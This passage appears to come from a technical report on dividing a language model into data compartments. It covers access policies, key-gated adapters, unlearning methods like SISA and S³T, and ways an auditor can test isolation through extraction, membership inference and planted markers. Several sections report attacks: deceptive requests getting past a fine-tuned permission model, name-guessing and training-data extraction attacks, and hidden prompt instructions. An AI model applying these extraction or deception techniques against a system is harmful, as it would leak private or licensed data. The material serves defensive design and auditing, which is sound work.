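FlexOlmo satisfies non-interference if the developer doesn't tune the router after merging the experts. Each owner's expert and router row then depend only on the public model and that owner's data, and the system can calculate each expert's share from the permitted experts' router rows alone.

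The optional tuning step changes this, because each owner's private data affects which public documents are used for tuning. Suppose a newspaper's archive consists mostly of court reports. Its classifier picks public pages about trials, and training on them adjusts the rows for every expert, including the public one. An archive about football would have led to slightly different rows. That difference remains when the newspaper's expert is off, so answers to non-subscribers still depend on the archive.

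Shi and colleagues require a guarantee that removing a module completely removes its data. Strictly speaking, the design meets this requirement only if the router is not tuned. Tuning probably leaves only a faint trace of the removed data, since that data affects the router only through the choice of public pages. Because tuning raised FlexOlmo's average score by only about one point, a developer with strict obligations could skip it. The developer could also tune a separate router for each access policy, using only the public pages picked by permitted owners, but this becomes impractical with many policies.

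GRAM's routing can't leak anything, because the access policy alone decides which modules run. Restricted information leaks through the shared core, which helps answer every user's queries. Roland and colleagues let 30 percent of restricted batches update the core in the children's stories experiment, and half in the dual-use experiment.

GRAM's good test results don't show that it satisfies even the weaker version of non-interference. The results are averages over many passages, while both definitions cover every possible request, including one that quotes half of a restricted sentence and asks for the rest. This difference matters a great deal for a client's code, where one leaked password can breach the contract. For virology, the main concern is whether the core retains enough knowledge to help someone do harm, so a faint statistical trace may not matter.

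### Training a model to withhold information

A company can also give a model restricted information and train it to reveal it only to people allowed to see it. Fazlija and colleagues tested this with an invented company's staff records. Employees could see their own data, and supervisors and the human resources department had wider access. The team fine-tuned small models on about 31,000 examples of correct behaviour, then tested them on 10,500 questions about new records. The table shows the percentage of questions that their best model, a compressed version of Qwen3-8B, handled correctly.

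| Type of request | Before fine-tuning | After fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Legitimate | 96.0 | 97.3 |
| From a supervisor about their staff | 92.4 | 88.7 |
| Malicious | 14.5 | 56.7 |
| Deceptive | 0.9 | 33.9 |
| All questions | 55.3 | 77.0 |

Fine-tuning helped a lot, but the model still failed on 43 percent of malicious requests and two thirds of deceptive ones. Its score on BIG-Bench Hard, a set of difficult reasoning tasks, also fell from 76.9 to 67.6 percent. A larger model, Qwen3-14B, scored only 73.7 percent overall after the same training. This method can't satisfy non-interference even with a high score, because the restricted information reaches the model and protecting it depends on the model handling every request correctly.

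*Activation-Space Anchored Access Control for Multi-Class Permission Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) describes a way to enforce permissions without further training, by adjusting the model's internal representations as it answers. The restricted knowledge stays in the weights, so this method too depends on the adjustment working every time. With separate modules, no wording of a request can bring out information from a module that isn't running.

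### Adapters that need a key

*Tokenized Key-Gated Adapter Routing* (Shaaban and Elmahallawy, 2026) describes LOCKET, a system that uses a secret key to switch between adapters. An organization trains one adapter on its private documents and another on a copy with names and other personal details masked. An authorized request begins with the key, a special token known only to the organization. A small router loads the first adapter if the key is valid and the second if it is missing or invalid.

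The router chooses an adapter using only the model's internal state at the position of the key. In this kind of model, the state at each token depends only on that token and the ones before it, so nothing the user writes after the key can affect the choice. This protects the system against instructions hidden in a prompt. The router picked the right adapter every time in the reported tests, and it added less than 4 percent to the response time.

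In one test using judgments from the European Court of Human Rights, an attacker tried to pick a masked person's name from 50 candidates. An attacker using Qwen3-8B succeeded 52.6 percent of the time with the key and 7.5 percent without it. Random guessing would succeed 2 percent of the time.

LOCKET doesn't satisfy non-interference, because users without a key get an adapter trained on masked versions of the same documents. Masking removes a patient's name but leaves the rest of the case. The researchers measured the leakage by testing whether an attacker could tell which documents an adapter had trained on, using a score where 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. For a smaller model, Llama-3.2-1B, the score was about 0.69 with the key and 0.63 without it. When they trained the adapter for users without a key with differential privacy instead of masking, its score fell to 0.50.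 Their ε of about 8 gives only a weak formal guarantee, so the defence worked much better against this attack than the guarantee implies.

A developer could satisfy non-interference by giving users without a key either the base model alone or an adapter trained only on text they may use. It's unclear why LOCKET uses a neural network to check the key. Its router came close to accepting some ordinary words as keys, so the team had to train it on those words, which an exact comparison in conventional software would have made unnecessary. LOCKET also loads only one adapter per request, so a user with permission for two compartments can't combine them.

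### Limiting how much an answer depends on one source

An author may be happy for everyone to use a model trained on her novel, as long as the model doesn't reproduce it. All users may then draw on all the compartments, but no answer should depend too heavily on any one of them. Vyas and colleagues (2023) proposed a definition of this requirement, called near access-freeness. *Provably Protecting Fine-Tuned LLMs from Training Data Extraction while Preserving Utility* (Segal, Elovici and Shabtai, 2026) restates the definition and shows where it falls short.

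The developer can divide the works into two halves and train a model on each, so that one of the two models has never seen the novel. It then combines them into a model *p* that stays close to both. In the usual version, for a request *x*, every possible output *y* and each of the two models *p*ᵢ,

*p*(*y* | *x*) ≤ *e*^k · *p*ᵢ(*y* | *x*).

If *k* is small, the combined model is hardly more likely to produce a passage from the novel than a model that never trained on it. The standard method takes the lower of the two models' probabilities for each token, then scales the results so they add up to one.

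Segal and colleagues give an example with ten possible tokens. One model has memorized a text and gives its next token a probability of 0.91 and each of the others 0.01. The other model gives every token 0.1. Taking the lower probability for each token leaves 0.1 for the memorized token and 0.01 for each of the other nine, a total of 0.19. After scaling, the memorized token has a probability of 0.1 / 0.19 = 0.53, well below 0.91 but still more than five times what the other model gave it. If the same thing happened at each of 20 tokens in a row, the chance of reproducing the passage would fall from about 15 percent to about 1 in 380,000. But the formal limit would allow a probability more than 10¹⁴ times that of the model without the text, so it guarantees very little. Segal and colleagues also extracted training text from earlier systems based on near access-freeness.

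Their own method first divides each model's probabilities by their geometric mean, so that one very high value doesn't push down all the others. In the example, this reduces the memorized token's probability to 0.15. It then keeps only the most important differences between each fine-tuned model and the base model. In tests, the method resisted extraction better than the earlier methods, with no visible loss of quality. They also prove a much smaller limit, but it applies to the rescaled probabilities, so it can't be compared directly with the original limit.

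Near access-freeness fails if a copy of the novel ends up in both halves of the data. It also works against a developer that licenses a newspaper for its exclusive stories, because only one of the two models will have been trained on a given exclusive, and the combined model will tend to suppress it. The method suits works whose writers object to copying but not to training. It can't replace an access policy, because it treats all users alike.

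### Tracing an answer to its sources

A compartmentalized system can record which modules ran for each answer, how much weight each had, and which passages it retrieved. If the system satisfies non-interference, this record can rule out sources. For example, if a newspaper's module was off and the search returned none of its articles, the answer did not depend on the newspaper's archive.

The record is much weaker evidence that a source did contribute. A module with a share of 0.67 makes no difference if it predicts the same next word as the public expert. Similarly, a passage in the prompt may have no effect on the answer. The developer can run the request again without the module and compare the answers, but this test fails when two sources contain the same fact. If two newspapers both reported a minister's resignation, removing either one leaves the answer unchanged, so the test shows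 no contribution from either. The record also doesn't show which article a module learned from, or which sources in the shared core were behind an answer.

*AI's data scarcity problem can be solved through existing techniques*, from the non-profit OpenMined, attributes the difficulty to addition. Both 1 + 6 and 2 + 5 make 7, so nobody can recover the original numbers from the total, and training adds together the effects of billions of examples in a similar way. OpenMined proposes keeping common knowledge such as grammar in a shared part of the model and storing source-specific information separately.

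This is part of a proposal called attribution-based control. Data owners would decide which of a model's predictions their data supports, and users would decide which sources their answers rely on. In the systems described so far, owners have to trust the developer to enforce the access policy. Under this proposal, each owner could keep its data or module on its own server and choose which requests to support. Trask and Strahm, in *Unlocking a Million Times More Data for AI*, compare the payments owners would receive to the royalties musicians earn when someone plays their songs. They want the US government to fund a development programme modelled on ARPANET, the forerunner of the internet.

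They argue that owners would then share far more data. The world holds an estimated 180 zettabytes of data, about a billion times as much as the largest known training sets, but bytes are a poor measure of how much of it would improve a language model. OpenMined more narrowly estimates that people write about 55 quadrillion tokens a year, mostly in private messages. That is about 3,500 times the size of the largest training sets, though much of it would stay private no matter how good the controls were.

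The two publications also differ on how ready the technology is. Trask and Strahm say that attribution-based control is achievable now and that the main components only need to be assembled. OpenMined lists three assumptions that still need testing: that a network can separate common knowledge from knowledge specific to one source, that the specific part can be divided by owner, and that the pieces can be combined efficiently. FlexOlmo provides evidence for the last two on a modest scale, with seven simulated owners.

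Trask and Strahm's plan for protecting users makes it harder for owners to control how their modules are used. Encryption would hide each question from the owner whose module helps to answer it, so the owner couldn't read the question before deciding whether to support it. The owner would have to write rules in advance for software to apply inside the encrypted system. Rules about who is asking, such as a list of subscribers, would be fairly easy to apply. But a rule against helping with misleading political advertisements would need software that can recognize them, and that software would make mistakes.

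## Retiring a compartment when its permission ends

An access policy can block some users from the newspaper archive while others keep using it. When the licence ends on 31 December 2028, the developer must block everyone, and usually must also destroy part of the system. This takes four steps: finding everything the archive influenced, switching the archive off, deleting or retraining the affected parts, and recording what was done.

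### Switching off, deleting and retraining

The search starts with the labels, which show which files went into the compartment and which module trained on them. The developer then traces the archive's influence to copies in other compartments, the search index, a router tuned using the archive, and any model or dataset that the module was used to create. The search should happen well before the deadline, because its results determine how much retraining is needed.

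The developer can switch the archive off by removing it from every access policy. This takes effect immediately and is easy to reverse, so it suits a dispute that may end in a new licence. It also lets the developer see what the service would lose before deleting anything. But it doesn't satisfy a contract that requires deletion.

If a contract requires removing the data's influence from the model when permission ends, deleting the module is enough if the isolation is exact. In GRAM, the core also learned from restricted text, so some of that text's influence remains after a module is deleted. Removing it requires retraining the core.

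| Action | What remains | Rule it could satisfy |
|---|---|---|
| Switch the module off | All the weights | A limit on who may use the data, or a temporary suspension |
| Delete the module | The other modules and the core, with any trace the core absorbed | The end of a licence for the whole compartment, if isolation is exact |
| Retrain every part the data reached | Only weights trained without the data | Erasure of one record inside a module, or an order that covers every model trained partly on the data |

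### Retraining one shard at a time

Much of the work on cheaper retraining builds on a method called SISA. Bourtoule, Chandrasekaran and colleagues (2019), in *Machine Unlearning*, a paper published at a security conference in 2021, named it after its four parts:

1. Sharded: the developer splits the data at random into equal shards.
2. Isolated: it trains a separate model on each shard, and the models exchange nothing during training.
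3. Sliced: it feeds each model its shard in slices, adding one slice at a time to those already in use, and saves a checkpoint before each new slice.
4. Aggregated: every model votes on the answer, and the majority wins.

To delete an item, the developer finds the model that trained on it, loads the checkpoint saved before training on the item's slice, and retrains from there without the item. A simple vote combines the models' predictions, because a combiner trained on the data might need retraining too.

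Suppose there are 20 shards and 10 deletion requests for items scattered at random. A given shard escapes all ten with probability 0.95¹⁰, or about 0.60. The expected share of the data that the developer must retrain on is therefore

1 − (1 − 1/20)¹⁰ ≈ 0.40,

or about 8 of the 20 shards. Handling the requests one by one would cost slightly more, about 50 percent in total, because some shards would need retraining twice. With 60 requests the share reaches 95 percent. This fits what Bourtoule and colleagues found, that sharding stops saving time once there are about three times as many requests as shards.

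Even with a very large number of slices, slicing makes retraining the shard at most 1.5 times faster for one random deletion. Each stage of training goes over all the earlier slices again, so the late stages are the longest, and the developer must repeat them after nearly every deletion.

The team tested SISA on image and shopping data, with 20 shards of 50 slices each.

| Dataset | Deletion requests | Speed-up over full retraining | Accuracy lost, in percentage points |
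|---|---|---|---|
| Purchase (shopping records) | 8 | 4.63× | Under 2 |
| SVHN (photos of house numbers) | 18 | 2.45× | Under 2 |
| Mini-ImageNet (photos in 100 classes) | 4 | 8.01× | 16.7 |
| ImageNet (photos in 1,000 classes) | 39 | 1.36× | 19.45 |

The speed-up depends mainly on the number of requests. It is smallest for ImageNet, because 39 random requests hit about 86 percent of the shards, and largest for Mini-ImageNet, even though that is also a hard task. The accuracy loss depends on the difficulty of the task, since a twentieth of ImageNet contains few examples of each class.

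Starting every shard's model from the same pretrained model, like using a shared core, reduces the loss of accuracy. When the team started from a model pretrained on ImageNet and split a smaller set of photos into ten shards, accuracy fell by only about 4 points. Sharing a core matters even more for language models, because 20 complete models would take a lot of storage, and running them all for every answer would take a lot of computation. *DP2Unlearning* (2025) calls SISA impractical for language models for this reason. Most later designs, including AdapterSwap, instead train a small adapter on each group of data. In one that Achille and colleagues describe for image classification, a deletion took as little as 0.3 percent of the computation needed for full retraining, though the model made more errors.

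### Grouping by expiry date

If the ten items in the example all expire on the same day, the developer can put them in one shard. It then retrains on 5 percent of the data instead of 40. If everything else in the shard expires that day too, the developer deletes the shard's model and doesn't need to retrain.

Grouping can also help when nobody knows when permissions will end but some people are more likely to ask for deletion than others. Bourtoule and colleagues simulated a company with users in three countries, where people in one country asked for deletion ten times as often as people in another. Sorting the data by likelihood of deletion reduced the expected retraining but lowered accuracy from 95.7 to 94.4 percent. They also warn that the people most likely to ask may be those a model already treats badly. If so, their data ends up together in a few small shards, and the model may become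 even less fair to them.

The main difficulty is that dates and topics rarely match. Suppose a developer licenses text on law, sport and cooking from four publishers, whose contracts end in 2027, 2028, 2029 and 2030. It could divide the text in three ways:

- By topic, it gets three coherent modules, but every publisher's departure means retraining all three.
- By date, it gets four modules and can delete one each year without any retraining. However, each module learns law from only a quarter of the legal text, and a legal question may need all four.
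- By topic and date, it gets twelve modules, each with a twelfth of the text, which may be too little to train any of them well.

With slicing, the developer can instead keep three topic modules and train each one on the text with the longest licence first and the shortest last, saving a checkpoint before each publisher's text. At the end of 2027, it goes back to the checkpoint from before the last slice and deletes the later weights. The modules need no retraining, and each still covers a whole topic. The developer has to store a few extra checkpoints, but these take up little space if the modules are adapters. This works only if the licences end in the expected order. If the publisher with the longest licence leaves early, the developer has to retrain all three modules from the start.

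Training order also matters for the shared core. In *Unlearning at Scale*, Abdullah X (2025) logged training runs in enough detail to repeat them exactly from a checkpoint. To delete documents, the program loads the last checkpoint before any of them appeared, then repeats the rest of the run with blanks in their place. On models of up to 2.8 billion parameters, the result was bit-for-bit identical to a separate run that gave the documents no weight.

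How much this saves depends on where the earliest deleted document falls. If *m* documents are scattered at random through one pass over the data, the developer has to repeat on average about

*m* / (*m* + 1)

of the run, which is half for one document and 95 percent for 20. In one test, 203 documents that came late in the run required repeating 41 percent of the steps. Had they been scattered, the expected figure would have been over 99 percent. A developer that must put expiring text in the core should therefore leave it until late in pretraining. The method has only been shown to work on a single graphics card, on short runs that continued from existing models, and it can't be applied to a model whose developer kept no such log.

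### Deleting one document from a compartment that stays

A patient may ask a hospital to erase her notes while thousands of other patients' notes stay. If her notes are in a datastore, the developer deletes them and rebuilds the index. If a module was trained on them, the obvious option is to retrain it without them, perhaps after collecting a month's requests. Retraining can be a lot of work for one record, and until it is finished, the hospital's staff either do without the module or keep using one trained on her notes.

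*Towards Scalable Exact Machine Unlearning Using Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning* (Basu Roy Chowdhury, Choromanski and colleagues, 2024) presents S³T, a system that avoids most of this retraining by splitting a compartment into slices and its adapter into groups of layers. The first group trains on slice 1 and is then frozen. The second trains on slices 1 and 2, the third on slices 1 to 3, and so on. If a patient's notes were in slice 3 of 4, the developer turns off the third and fourth groups. The first two were never trained on her notes, so the isolation is exact, and the module keeps working with half its adapter layers.

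A deletion from slice 1 would disable everything trained in the order 1-2-3-4, so the developer trains several versions in advance, with the slices in rotated orders: 1-2-3-4, 4-1-2-3, 3-4-1-2 and 2-3-4-1. After a deletion from slice 1, the last version still has three usable slices. If slice 2 then has a deletion, the best remaining version has two. When some slices are more likely than others to lose records, a matching algorithm picks orders that tend to put those slices late.

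With 32 slices and eight versions, the system handled 1.6 times as many deletion requests as SISA before it needed retraining from scratch. Over 1,000 requests, SISA spent 2.8 times as long on deletion. Training in slices did little harm to quality. Llama 2 with 13 billion weights scored 51.6 percent on MMLU when trained this way, compared with 51.8 percent after ordinary fine-tuning.

These figures come from different experiments. The language model experiments show that training in slices works, but the team measured deletion time on a small image dataset. With each request, the module also loses everything that the disabled layers learned from other patients. Disabling layers doesn't delete them, so to satisfy an erasure request, the developer should also destroy those layers in every version that trained on the patient's notes.

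### A directory for each user

Some data is personal enough that each person can have a separate module. Schneider, Schoenegger and Bariach (2026), in *Separable Expert Architecture*, describe an assistant that adapts to its users while keeping everything it learns about each one in a directory of 2 to 5 megabytes. All users share a frozen base model and four LoRA adapters, for security, code, data and general questions. A user's directory holds three things:

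- a few numbers that shift how much the system relies on each shared adapter;
- vectors that change the style of the answers, for example their length or formality, when added to the model's internal state;
- a very small personal LoRA adapter.

The shared weights stay frozen during personalization. To remove a user, the developer first runs the system without that user's directory and compares its answers with stored answers from the unpersonalized system. The developer then overwrites the directory with zeros and logs the deletion and the test result.

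The team tried this with four invented users on two models. A comparison passed if the difference in word frequencies was no more than about twice the normal variation between answers. With Phi-3.5-mini, 82 percent of comparisons passed, and with Llama-3.1-8B, 89 percent did. With the directory absent, the system is the same as the one it is compared with, apart from random variation in wording, so the failures are not evidence of leftover data. The pass rate depends mostly on the threshold. It falls to 24 and 17 percent at one times the normal variation and rises to 97 and 99 percent at three times. Such a test might detect a software fault, such as a program that keeps using a copy of the directory in memory, but the guarantee that no data is left over comes from the system's design.

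The design suits preferences better than knowledge. A hospital that gave every patient a directory could easily delete any one of them, but its model would learn nothing from what the patients have in common. The directories are also a target for thieves, since a stolen one might work on anyone's copy of an open base model. Schneider and colleagues also suggest updating the shared adapters from users' conversations, with differential privacy. That would leave a small trace of each user in the shared weights, which deleting the user's directory would not remove.

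### What outlives the module

Backups are the simplest problem. Restoring one from before the deletion brings the module back, so the developer needs to keep a list of deletions and repeat them after every restore. The developer can also encrypt each module with its own key and destroy that key when the module is deleted, as Chakraborttii and colleagues proposed for deleted vectors. Stored answers are easier to miss. Many services keep replies to common questions, and a reply based on the news archive can still reach users after the archive's module is gone. If the developer records which modules ran for each answer, it can tell which replies to clear.

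A core model fine-tuned while the news module is running comes to depend on the news archive. Before training any model that must stay in use after a module's permission ends, the developer should therefore switch that module off.

Distillation, which trains a small "student" model to imitate a larger "teacher", also passes on the influence of training data, though perhaps little of its exact wording. In *Memorization Dynamics in Knowledge Distillation for Language Models* (2026), Borkar, Chadha and colleagues fine-tuned a teacher with 12 billion weights on a million web passages, then trained a student with 1.4 billion to match its probabilities on the same passages. Given 50 tokens of a passage, the teacher reproduced the next 50 exactly for 0.33 percent of passages, the student for 0.07 percent, and a model of the student's size with ordinary fine-tuning for 0.17 percent. The teacher had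 memorized 1,955 passages that the ordinary model had not, and the student reproduced only 18 of them. Students trained on text written by the teacher, rather than on its probabilities, memorized 2.7 times as many such passages.

This offers a publisher little reassurance, because a model can depend on a text that it can't recite. *Leaky Students* (Lu, Patterson and colleagues, 2026) studied a method in which the student writes its own answers and the teacher, which can see private records, corrects them token by token. The student's answers revealed which records the teacher had been shown, even where standard tests on fixed reference answers found little. *Membership and Memorization in LLM Knowledge Distillation* (2025) found that students had memorized as many tokens as their teacher for 11.35 percent of private samples, although this may include samples that neither model remembered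 well.

If a student model learns from a whole system, deleting any part of the teacher's data means retraining the whole student. Quan, Li and Montana (2025) avoid this in *Efficient Verified Machine Unlearning for Distillation* by dividing the student as well. In the most divided version, 32 teachers each train one of 32 students, so a deletion from one teacher's data affects only one student, and updating the students takes about a thirty-second of the time. Accuracy on handwritten digits was 97.16 percent, compared with 97.08 percent when every student learned from all the teachers. They tested only image classifiers, and on a harder dataset the teachers themselves were right only 30.5 percent of the time. But the principle carries over to language models, so a small version of the news module should learn only from that module and have the same expiry date.

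Synthetic text needs an expiry date too. Text generated by the news module should expire with the archive. If several compartments were on when the system generated the text, it should expire on the earliest of their expiry dates.

A developer can't recall weights that other people have downloaded, but it can stop distributing them and ask known recipients to delete their copies. *SoK*, a survey of unlearning (Ren, Xing and colleagues, 2025), notes that the GDPR similarly requires an organization that has made personal data public to take reasonable steps to tell others processing the data about an erasure request. A publisher whose contract requires deletion will want more than that, so a compartment with an expiry date doesn't belong in a model with public weights.

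### When nobody built compartments

Most existing models have no module to delete. Achille and colleagues use the term "model disgorgement" for removing improperly used data and its effects on a model. They sort the methods by when the developer has to act and by how certain the removal is.

| When the developer acts | Certain removal | Removal up to a small trace |
|---|---|---|
| After training, with no preparation | Retraining from scratch | Unlearning |
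| During training, to make later removal cheap | Compartmentalization | – |
| During training, to make later removal unnecessary | Dataset emulation | Differential privacy |

Dataset emulation means training a model on the original data, using it to generate a synthetic dataset that is deliberately unlike the original, and training the final model only on the synthetic data. Achille and colleagues argue that the synthetic data acts as a "clean room" and should be usable without affecting the protected parts of the originals. This conflicts with the rule that synthetic text should expire with its source. Their argument is about copyright, which protects particular expression, and may be correct in that context. But dataset emulation wouldn't satisfy a contract that forbids any model derived from the archive, because the synthetic data is still computed from the archive. In their experiment,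 emulation also made a flower classifier much less accurate. It was right 52 percent of the time when trained on emulated images, compared with 96 percent for one trained on the real photographs.

Retraining from scratch removes the data for certain, but it is expensive, and even a model retrained on the same data can behave differently enough to disrupt software that relies on the old one. The remaining option is unlearning, which *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024) presents as a possible remedy when nobody dealt with the problem while collecting the data or training the model.

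The basic method, gradient ascent, reverses training by adjusting the weights to make the unwanted text less probable, usually while training on other text to limit the damage. It ruins the model if taken too far, and several variants exist mainly to slow this down. Ren and colleagues distinguish methods that aim to remove knowledge from those that only suppress it, such as RMU. They report growing evidence that many methods meant to remove knowledge also only suppress it. This fits the tests of MaxEnt and RMU described earlier, in which a little fine-tuning brought back much of the missing knowledge.

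Some recent methods leave the original weights unchanged. *Disentangling Forgetting from Utility* (2026) inserts small adapters after some of the feed-forward networks and trains them to disrupt what the model learned from the unwanted text. This takes little compute and is easy to undo, which is useful for a developer that keeps its weights private. But anyone with the weights can remove the adapters and recover the original model.

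Ren and colleagues suggest that suppression may be enough for harmful knowledge, while data protection law may require removal. Even for harmful knowledge, suppression is enough only while users can't fine-tune the model or obtain its weights. When a licence expires, unlearning is best seen as a stopgap that makes the model less likely to quote the archive until the developer can train a replacement.

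### What to record

Inspecting the finished weights can't prove that a deletion took place, because training on different data can produce the same weights and repeated runs on the same data can produce different ones. Bourtoule and colleagues therefore base their guarantee on the training procedure, and suggest that regulators could inspect the code. For the news archive, the developer should record the contract that ended, the files and weights it deleted, the checkpoint it restored, any retraining, the derived models and datasets it checked, and the copies it could not reach.

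Such records take little space. In Abdullah X's largest run, the log of training steps and document identifiers took up 4.1 megabytes, while a single checkpoint took up 11.1 gigabytes. Checkpoints need their own expiry dates, because any checkpoint saved after the archive entered training is still influenced by it.

The log can also be a privacy problem. If it identifies a patient's notes by her name or hospital number, the hospital still holds personal data about her after erasing the notes. X recommends replacing such identifiers with coded ones that only the holder of a secret key can link to a person.

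## Testing whether a compartment is isolated

When the news licence ends, the publisher receives the developer's record of the deletion but can't look inside the model to confirm it. An auditor can assess the claim by testing the system's outputs and examining how the developer built the system. If the developer claims only to have restricted a compartment, the auditor uses the same methods but tests the system as a user who lacks permission to access that compartment.

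### Choosing a comparison

Suppose the auditor switches the archive off, types the first half of an old article, and gets the next sentence back word for word. The archive may have leaked into the core, or the sentence may be easy to guess. A reference model that never saw the archive helps to distinguish the two. If it completes the sentence just as often, the result is not evidence of a leak.

Bogen and colleagues point out two weaknesses in such comparisons. Copies of the articles may remain in the other training data, in which case both models have been trained on the text and the auditor sees no difference. Training is also partly random, so the auditor would need several reference models to estimate how much variation to expect from chance.

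Few developers can afford even one reference model at full size, but there are cheaper substitutes:

- The developer can train small models with and without the archive. However, leakage and memorization both change with size, so the result may not hold for the full system.
- If the developer froze the core before training the module, the frozen core can serve as the reference. In FlexOlmo this is the public model, which every data owner already has. GRAM has no such model, because its core also learns from restricted text.
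- The publisher can pick a few hundred published articles at random and withhold them from the archive it delivers. With the module off, the system should predict the withheld and delivered articles equally well.

The random choice is important because other comparisons can be misleading. Articles written after the model's training ended mention new people and events, so a model may predict them less accurately than the archive even if it trained on neither group. Comparing the archive with unpublished drafts can also mislead, because other websites quote and discuss what a newspaper publishes, and the model may have learned from those websites.

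### Extracting text

The most direct test is to try to make the model reproduce its training data. Shi and colleagues did this with FlexOlmo to find out how much of their own data owners expose when they share an expert. They took 10,000 documents from the mathematics dataset, gave the model the first 32 tokens of each, and had it write the next 256. They repeated this ten times per document, with some randomness in the choice of words. They counted a document as extracted if any attempt was at least 90 percent similar to the original, based on how many characters would have to change to make the two match.

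| Model | Documents extracted |
|---|---|
| Public model, which never saw the mathematics data | 0.1% |
| Mathematics expert alone | 1.6% |
| Merged FlexOlmo, including the mathematics expert | 0.7% |
| Model deliberately overfitted by 100 passes over a small dataset | 60% |

The public model "extracted" about ten documents it had never seen. The team read some of these and found openings with practically only one possible continuation, as a list of multiples might have. Without this baseline, an auditor who recovered ten documents after a deletion would wrongly conclude that the data was still in the model. The baseline also shows that training on the data accounts for about 1.5 of the expert's 1.6 percentage points, and 0.6 of the merged model's 0.7.

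The overfitted model serves as a positive control. If the test had found almost nothing in that model either, the low rates for the other models would have meant little.

Shi and colleagues chose mathematics because it was their smallest closed dataset and its expert was trained on three passes through it, so they expect lower rates for the other closed datasets. They did not report the rate for the merged model with the mathematics expert switched off, which an auditor would need to check a deletion. If the isolation is exact, that rate should be close to 0.1 percent.

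Ten attempts can miss a good deal. If a model has a 1 percent chance of reproducing a document on each attempt, the chance of seeing it at least once in ten is

1 − 0.99¹⁰ ≈ 0.096,

or about one in ten. The test also misses paraphrases, and documents that the model would reproduce only from a different opening.

### Inferring what a model trained on

A model can show signs of having trained on an article without being able to recite it. Membership inference looks for these signs, most simply by checking whether the model's loss on the article is unusually low. The strongest attacks train many reference models, some with the article and some without, to determine what loss is unusually low for that article.

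To see how well this works, Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues trained more than 4,000 models, with 10 million to a billion weights, for *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models* (2025). They measured success by AUC, the probability that the attack gives a random training document a higher score than a random unseen one, so guessing would score 0.5. With 128 reference models per attack and one pass over the training data, the AUC was between 0.55 and 0.70, depending on the model. Repeating the training data made the attack easier, and for a model with 140 million weights, the AUC rose from 0.57 after one pass to 0.80 after ten.

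So an ordinary model that trained on the archive once, with no isolation, might pass this test. This makes a failed attack weak evidence that a compartment is isolated, especially since most auditors can't train 128 reference models.

The results also show why an auditor shouldn't rely on a single test. Of the 1,000 documents that the attack most confidently identified as training data, 713 were, compared with about 500 expected by guessing. Yet the team could not extract any of them in a realistic number of attempts. They estimated that an attacker would need about 230,000 attempts for a 90 percent chance of extracting the easiest one.

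A positive result is hard to interpret too. Rezaei and Liu (2022), in *On the Discredibility of Membership Inference Attacks*, found that such attacks often flag unseen samples that closely resemble a training sample, which gives an accused developer a way to challenge the auditor. Zhang, Das and colleagues (2024), in *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained*, make a stronger objection. A publisher accusing a developer must show that the attack would rarely flag an article the model had not trained on, but an outsider can't find out how this particular model would have behaved without the article. A developer that cooperates with an audit can supply reference models, so the objection applies mainly to outsiders.

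### Experiments with inserted text

Researchers seldom know how often a text appears in a large model's training data, which makes it hard to tell what a test can detect. *HUBBLE* (Wei, Godbole and colleagues, 2025) solved this by training language models in pairs. One model in each pair trained on ordinary web text, and the other trained on the same text plus passages from books, biographies and exam questions, each inserted a randomly chosen number of times, from 0 to 256. This makes the first model a true reference model for the second.

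The table shows the AUC of a simple loss-based attack on the study's largest model, which had 8 billion weights and was trained on 500 billion tokens.

| Inserted text | 1 copy | 4 copies | 16 copies | 64 copies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Passages from little-read books | 0.54 | 0.56 | 0.73 | 1.00 |
| Biographies | 0.54 | 0.65 | 0.90 | 1.00 |
| Exam questions | 0.53 | 0.63 | 0.86 | 1.00 |

The attack identified text repeated 64 times almost perfectly but did little better than guessing on text that appeared once. Loss was still a more sensitive measure than a test for word-for-word repetition. For some news-like passages, a difference in loss was clear at 4 copies, while the repetition test needed 16.

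With the same number of copies, models also memorized less when the whole corpus was larger. Memorization of text inserted only in the first quarter of training had faded by the end, while text inserted only in the last quarter was easier to extract than text spread throughout. Wei and colleagues therefore recommend placing sensitive data early. This conflicts with the advice to put expiring text late in pretraining, where removing it takes less computation. A developer that expects to retrain can still put the text late, but the model will be more likely to reproduce it until the licence ends.

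These findings mean that a small archive could pass most of an auditor's tests because the core trained on it early and only once. The core's weights would still depend on the archive, so a claim of exact isolation would be false.

### Planting marker texts

A publisher can make its data easier to test by adding something recognizable before delivering it. Zhang and colleagues give the example of a news provider that attaches a random nine-digit number to each article. The auditor later calculates the model's loss on the real number and on the alternatives that the publisher might have drawn, then ranks them from lowest to highest. If the model never trained on the real number, its rank is a matter of luck. With *N* possible numbers, the chance that the real one lands among the lowest *k* is at most

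*k* / *N*.

There are a billion nine-digit numbers, so the chance of a number ranking among the lowest thousand by luck is at most one in a million. In practice, the auditor can estimate the rank from a random sample of alternatives. The auditor doesn't need a reference model, because the numbers the publisher didn't draw provide the comparison. But the test works only if the publisher draws the number at random and the developer doesn't know which text to remove.

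The experiments with inserted text suggest that a model may not memorize a marker it has seen only once. Repeating the same string makes it easier to memorize, but also easier for the developer's filters to find and delete. Cui, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Data Watermarking in Language Models by Injecting Fictitious Knowledge*, instead plant several plausible passages about an invented subject and its attributes. These passages are harder to filter out, and the model retains the invented facts after further training. An auditor can test for the facts by asking the model questions, without access to its weights or probabilities. The facts should be harmless, since the model may repeat them to users.

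The auditor should test the model for the markers with the module on and then off. If they appear only with the module on, that is good evidence that the planted passages stayed in the module. If they don't appear either way, the test was too weak to show anything. The publisher should plant markers before the developer labels the corpus, so that the test covers labelling as well as training. Markers still can't reveal leaks from documents that are harder to classify than the marked ones.

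### Recognizing a whole dataset

An archive may leave a statistical pattern in a model that no single article reveals. Gobeajă, Hodoroagă and colleagues (2026) looked for such patterns in *idSCD*, using small models that classify text, for example by emotion. Their method measures how strongly a model associates each of several thousand keywords with each label, then compares these associations with those of a model trained only on the dataset in question. A close match suggests that the first model was trained on that dataset too.

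The method had an AUC of 0.98 for datasets about emotions, 0.95 for medical abstracts, and 0.91 for English texts by writers with different native languages. It separated the datasets perfectly in a preliminary experiment, but that experiment also used models trained on everything except the dataset being tested. An auditor with such a model would already have a reference model.

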